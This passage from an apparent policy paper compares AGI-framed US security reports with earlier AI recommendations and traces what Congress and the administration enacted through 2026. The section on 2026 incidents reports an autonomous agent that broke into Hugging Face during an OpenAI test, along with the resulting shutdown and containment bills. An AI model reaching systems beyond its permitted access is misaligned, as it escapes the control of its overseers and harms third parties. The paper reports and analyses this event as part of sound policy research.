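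The commission's executive summary and overall findings mention AGI once, in a remark about a "Silicon Valley-fueled race" to AGI or superintelligence. The commissioners thought policymakers should focus as much on getting AI used across society as on that race. They saw "no single Sputnik moment or narrow Manhattan Project" in AI, much as the NSCAI had said that AI was not like the race to the moon.

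The Trump administration's documents also refer to AI as a whole, but in a more competitive tone. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and ordered wider access to data and more computing power. It also required the department to deploy new models within 30 days, a rule that Sean Courtney calls "AI Model Parity" in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. Secretary Pete Hegseth sums up the approach as "Speed wins; speed dominates" in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

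Most of this would be familiar to the 2021 commissioners, who wanted the armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025. The 30-day rule is the least familiar part, and it reflects a change in the technology, since in 2021 nobody could buy a general model that a company replaced every few months.

The table compares these documents with work on AGI. For the Atlantic Council, it uses only the executive summary and overall findings.

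| Proposal | In work on AGI | In recent documents on AI generally |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales to China | Stokes at CNAS; *Superintelligence Strategy* | Atlantic Council ("calibrated" controls) |
| More electricity or computing power | Two Moonshots participants | Atlantic Council; Department of War |
| More public money for AI research | SCSP | Atlantic Council |
| Stronger cybersecurity for AI | SCSP, for AGI | Atlantic Council |
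| Cooperation with allies | SCSP, on AGI security | Atlantic Council, on most of the technology |
| Fast adoption by government | Rarely a recommendation | Atlantic Council; Department of War |
| Easier immigration for top talent | None | Atlantic Council |
| Crash program or moonshots for AGI | USCC; SCSP | None |
| Options to attack or sabotage a rival's AGI | SCSP; *Superintelligence Strategy* | None |

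Five of the nine proposals appear in reports from both before and after the AGI framing, so the framing did not originate them. It may still have made them more popular or more expensive, since a reader who expects AGI in two years will probably accept more spending on power plants.

Adoption and immigration, both central to the older agenda, are the only two proposals that appear solely in general documents. The Atlantic Council's commission called immigration reform an immediate priority under the same president for whom SCSP had written its memos. This slightly weakens the idea that the political climate kept visas out of the AGI reports, although a commission writing for both parties had more freedom than SCSP did in a memo to the president. The commission also shared the NSCAI's concern with public trust. It cited surveys in which 38 percent of Americans were excited about AI products,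 compared with about 80 percent of people in China, and argued that the United States could not compete if its citizens saw AI mainly as a threat.

The crash program and the attack options are the recommendations most likely to have come from the AGI framing, but people who already wanted a Manhattan Project may have chosen to write about AGI because it supported their case. The comparison is also imperfect because ideas from the AGI debate could have reached the Atlantic Council's report without the term. By 2026 every commissioner had been hearing about AGI for three years, and some worked for companies trying to build it.

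### The word and the technology

Improvements in AI systems explain much of what might look like an effect of the AGI framing. The Atlantic Council wrote that recent models, including Anthropic's Mythos, had fundamentally changed global security through their abilities in cyberattack and defense. Its commissioners therefore wanted the United States to keep its lead, to give companies, infrastructure operators and allies time to strengthen their defenses. Someone writing about AGI could have made the same argument in nearly the same words, but the commission based it on a model that already existed.

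Brundage wrote that his argument "does not depend on concepts like AGI" because corner-cutting gets more dangerous as systems improve, whatever they are called. Egan and colleagues at CNAS had likewise based their case for government testing on measured abilities. The chip controls of October 2022 came before both ChatGPT and the AGI reports.

Two RAND papers from 2026 offer a rough test of whether the term "AGI" changes the recommendations. Frelinger and Mueller put AGI in their title and recommended making the AI industry more resilient. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, folded AGI and superintelligence into the broader term "advanced AI" and also recommended resilience. He argued that the country that does best from AI will be the one with the largest gains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so avoiding accidents is a way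 of competing. Frelinger and Mueller's paper is mainly about preventing war and Jackson's is about net benefits, but many of the same measures could serve both purposes.

Kreps gave an AGI rationale for an existing policy. She praised the AI Action Plan of July 2025 for supporting open-weight models, arguing that outsiders can audit them and that this makes a race to AGI less prone to misunderstanding. An official who agreed with her would have another reason to continue the same policy.

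The term "AGI" did matter in SCSP's argument for a national program. SCSP (2025) counted at least two Chinese programs that openly aimed to achieve AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and contrasted them with the United States, which had "no explicitly named national AGI program". By this measure, China was ahead partly because of its institutes' names. American companies were building systems that their executives described as steps to AGI, but this work didn't count as a national program.

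Much of the argument for racing can be made without the term AGI. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a Harvard debate in which two teams of students argued over whether four Trump administration documents, including the Action Plan and the January 2026 memorandum, were enough to protect national security. The team in favor argued that falling behind was the greatest risk, that moving first was the best deterrent, and that an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later. The opposing team replied that winning a race is not a strategy. The published account does not mention AGI. The students were arguing assigned positions, so the debate is evidence of which arguments were available, not of what anyone believed.

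Both that team and the more aggressive participants in Two Moonshots relied on the idea that whoever gets there first keeps the advantage. AGI makes this idea easier to hold because it suggests a finish line, which gradual software improvement does not have. A crash program needs a finish line, and a plan to sabotage a rival just before it succeeds needs one even more. Officials can justify more chips, more testing or better security without deciding whether one exists. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' Capitol roundtable had come specifically to discuss AGI, but they shared the doubt about a finish line and warned against treating AGI as a simple race.

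## Were the earlier recommendations ever carried out, and did the AGI framing help?

Many proposals in the AGI reports also appear in the earlier ones, and the simplest explanation is that the government had not yet acted on them. An adviser who asked for a White House technology council in 2021 and didn't get one might well ask again in 2025, regardless of how AI had changed. Checking this means finding out what became of the earlier proposals and whether the AGI reports had more success.

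### The NSCAI's easier proposals

The NSCAI kept working after it submitted its final report. Defense Daily reported in 2021 that Bajraktari, its executive director, planned to spend about six months promoting the "low-hanging fruit", mainly for the next defense authorization act. He hoped the White House and Congress would take up the "big moves". The commission was well placed to lobby because departments had lent it civilian and military staff and congressional aides had worked closely with it, as Bajraktari wrote in the opening letter of the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Final Report*.

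By the time the commission shut down on October 1, 2021, Congress had written some of its recommendations into law. One example in the Wired article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) is a rule requiring the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. This change cost little and affected few people.

According to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Wired found the commission's recommendations in "over 190 laws" that year. Congress passed fewer than 100 laws on all subjects in 2021, so the figure probably counts provisions within laws, or bills that had not passed. It seems to be the only published count of the commission's successes.

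### The big moves

Of the commission's recommendations, Congress came closest to carrying out those on chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, well over the $15 billion minimum the commission had recommended, and a 25 percent tax credit, compared with the recommended 40 percent. The commission was not solely responsible, because a chip shortage during the pandemic had stopped production at car plants and given members of Congress their own reasons to act.

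The National AI Research Infrastructure reached only the pilot stage. The pilot, which the National Science Foundation began in January 2024, gives researchers access to computing power, data and models, some contributed by companies. It is much smaller than the permanent system the commission described.

The commission's research target fared worst. Non-defense AI spending reached about a fifth of the planned level in fiscal 2025 and would have had to grow almost tenfold in one year to reach $32 billion in 2026. No president created the Technology Competitiveness Council, which SCSP was still asking for in January 2025.

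One proposal missing from the AGI reports had largely been carried out before most of them appeared. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join them, but there was less reason to call for the pledge again two months later.

### Was the Pentagon ready by 2025?

Whether the Pentagon became "AI-ready" is harder to judge than whether it met a budget, because it can be ready for some uses of AI and not others. It created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in December 2021 to lead its AI work. The commissioners had considered a shortage of technical talent the greatest obstacle. But in December 2023, two years before their deadline, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department still had not fully defined or identified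 its AI workforce, so it could not say how many AI specialists it had.

The defense act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, also suggests that the Pentagon missed the deadline. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Congress ordered a standard way of assessing the department's AI models by June 2027, and assessments of its major systems by January 2028. Congress was also still trying to build the digitally skilled workforce that the commission had wanted by 2025, and it ordered secure test environments where staff with little technical skill can try out AI tools.

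Congress kept adding requirements on autonomous weapons, a subject the AGI reports mostly leave out. The 2024 act required the Pentagon to brief Congress whenever it changed its directive on such weapons. The 2025 act added yearly reports on approvals, and the 2026 act requires a notice within 30 days if the department waives the directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the 2027 act to write the review process into law, with standards for human judgment and a list of prohibited uses.

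### AGI enters a defense act

Mike Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon in a bill that the U.S. Senate (2025) received on July 31, 2025. That December, Congress enacted a version of the proposal as Section 1535 of the 2026 act, but named the committee the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee".

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text, which still mentions AGI. The committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve AGI. It must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop options for defending against it. It must also consider how AI would affect commanders and whether humans could override it.

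Congress defined "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. For "artificial intelligence" it used the definition from the 2019 act, which the NSCAI had also reproduced. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used a definition of AGI from IBM to explain the provision. The committee would have nearly the same work if "AGI" were replaced by "advanced AI".

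SCSP had proposed an AGI steering committee in January 2025, so the AGI reports may have influenced the name and the idea. But SCSP wanted a temporary body that would report to the president, and Congress created a group of senior defense officials led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That group is closer to the steering committee on emerging technology proposed in the NSCAI's final report, which the same two officials and a senior intelligence official would have led. The enacted committee is therefore coded as "redirected" and not "new".

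Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required only a meeting every three months and a report, due on January 31, 2027. Depending on when it first convened, the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. The section of law covering the committee expires at the end of 2027.

As of June 30, 2026, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April 1 deadline. The department did not have to announce it, so this is only weak evidence that it missed the deadline. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the plans within 60 days.

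Supporters of the AGI framing tried to extend it in the next act. In March, With Honor (2026), a group that backs bipartisan national security bills, asked senators to add AGI to the yearly report on China's military and to the duties of the Pentagon's AI office. The Senate committee's summary of its 2027 bill does not mention AGI in its section on cybersecurity, data and AI. It covers AI agents, autonomous weapons, data centers and the risk that soldiers who rely on AI will lose skills. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists separate House and Senate bills. Congress had not passed a final version by early December, so the act could still mention AGI.

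### No crash program for AGI

By December 2026 the government had not adopted the USCC's proposal for a program to acquire AGI. In November 2025 President Trump compared another project, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI, using federal data and supercomputers, and doesn't aim to build AGI.

The largest sum that might count as carrying out a recommendation is $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration asked for this amount in its 2027 budget request. It is more than the Manhattan Project cost, even after adjusting for inflation. The request appears alongside drones, under next-generation technologies and autonomous systems. The Senate committee also wants a plan for private data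 centers on military bases, which resembles SCSP's computing cluster, except that no general would be in charge.

The $46 billion was far from certain because it was part of a $350 billion request that Republicans would have to pass by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress had not passed the request by November 17, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and Democrats had just won both chambers. Even if it passed, nothing in the published descriptions would make the $46 billion an AGI program. But an administration that wanted the fastest route to AGI would presumably also want large data centers, so the spending would look much the same.

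### "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI

President Trump began to call AI "Super Intelligence", a usage that Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, contrasted with the phrase's original meaning. On September 29, 2026, he issued Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the new term incorporates the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The term therefore includes, for example, a program that predicts engine failures.

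Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had used "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans, which they considered dangerous enough to justify threats of sabotage. Trump adopted the term but not their concern. In a post that month, he had called fears of a superintelligence that threatens human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026).

The Pentagon followed in November by renaming its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. The department said that existing programs would "continue uninterrupted under the new banner", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Marine Corps likewise told its staff that rules on security, privacy and responsible use do not change with the name. The order also directs the president's science adviser to draft a new legal definition, so the label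 could later gain a distinct meaning. Until then, a sudden surge in mentions of "super intelligence" in federal documents will be almost no evidence of a change in policy.

Some of the institutions with the new name do have work to do. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which he said would coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and they answer to the president and his chief of staff. The Force is the closest equivalent so far to the White House council that the NSCAI proposed, but that council would have included cabinet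 secretaries and guided their budgets. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force told AI companies to report incidents.

Washington and Beijing also agreed in September to hold talks on AI, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. In 2021, the NSCAI had asked for talks with rivals about AI and crisis stability. It is too early to know whether the new talks will cover crisis stability.

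### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal OpenAI test. Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

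As introduced, the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Some of the text may therefore have been written before the breach, although the mismatch could also be due to haste.

The incident also affected bills that were already under way. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan oversight bill. The bill grew out of a June draft that predated the breach. Neither bill had become law by late November.

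The companies' accord with the White House, signed on the same day as the executive order, deals with the same kind of danger. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) notes that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord relies mainly on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to have minimum internal controls by the end of January and an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is roughly what had happened at Hugging Face, and the reason to prevent it does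 not depend on a forecast of AGI.

Export controls moved forward because of a different event. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that in November Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at a Singapore data center company accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared three bills for the final defense act. The bills would restrict sales of AI chips and chip-making machines and require a way to trace chips after export. Her sources were unnamed, and Congress still had to pass the act.

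### Attention, adoption and events

The timing suggests that the AGI framing won attention. Thirteen months after the USCC proposed a crash program, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a policy for AGI. The NSCAI had discussed AGI in a few paragraphs in 2021, and no such order followed. But chatbots improved a great deal in those years, so senators could have become interested in AGI without reading any of the reports.

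The AGI proposals have been adopted much less than the earlier ones. They produced one temporary committee, while the earlier reports contributed to chip subsidies and a number of defense provisions. The comparison is unfair to the AGI reports, which had about two years to take effect against nearly six for the NSCAI's. The change of administration in January 2025 also makes the two records hard to compare.

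The chip bills are the best evidence of how events affected policy. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. A year later, tougher bills survived the same stage. The AGI reports were available in both years, so they can't explain why the result changed. The Nvidia scandal is a much more likely explanation, but the midterm elections came in the same month. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

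But the three bills had been in the works for months before the scandal, and the case for restricting chip-making machines goes back to at least 2019. This is close to what Kingdon would have predicted, since the scandal opened a window for existing proposals. The AGI writers may have similarly helped with loss of control by making shutdown powers a familiar idea before July 2026. The Pentagon's ethics principles had required an off switch since 2020, though, so we can't tell from the timing where Lieu and Moran got the idea.

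### Do the unfulfilled proposals recur?

If proposals recur because nobody carried them out, most recurring proposals should be unfulfilled. If writers repeat them from habit, or because their institutions benefit, fulfilled proposals should recur about as often as unfulfilled ones. The table shows the results of this test for ten earlier proposals. No second coder has checked the judgments, and the ten are not a random sample.

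| Earlier proposal | Carried out by December 2026? | Recurs in the AGI reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI director reports to the deputy secretary | Yes, in 2021 | No |
| Pledges that humans control nuclear use | Mostly, in 2024 | No |
| Subsidies and tax credits for chip factories | Mostly, in 2022 | Yes |
| Controls on chip-making machines | Partly, from 2022 | Yes |
| Public computing for AI research | Partly, as a pilot | Yes (doubtful) |
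| Testing of AI systems | Partly | Yes |
| Pentagon "AI-ready" by 2025 | Partly | Rarely |
| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research | No | Yes |
| White House technology council | No | Yes, in reduced form |
| Visas and green cards for skilled workers | No | No |

Of the seven proposals that the government carried out only partly or not at all, five recur (71 percent), compared with one of the three that it mostly or fully carried out (33 percent). This suggests that proposals recur because they weren't carried out, but there are very few proposals to compare. The controls on chip-making machines could fairly count as carried out, since in 2022 the government went beyond the original request and restricted chips as well. The shares would then be four of six (67 percent) and two of four (50 percent), leaving little difference.

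Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because people also repeat unfulfilled proposals out of habit. Proposals that were carried out are more informative, but the chip subsidies are the only clear case of one being repeated. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had reason to want more American chip factories after 2022, since Taiwan still made most of the advanced chips. By contrast, the visa reforms had not been carried out, yet the AGI reports do not ask for them.

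The AGI reports rarely recommend that the Pentagon adopt AI, though this should be one of the most repeated proposals if the financial interests of NSCAI members decided which recommendations recur. It is reasonable to suspect such an influence. According to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security*, members' companies competed for Pentagon contracts, and Schmidt had invested in a defense contractor. The commission had also recommended that the Pentagon buy computing from "a pool of vetted cloud companies" and use commercial AI for its paperwork.
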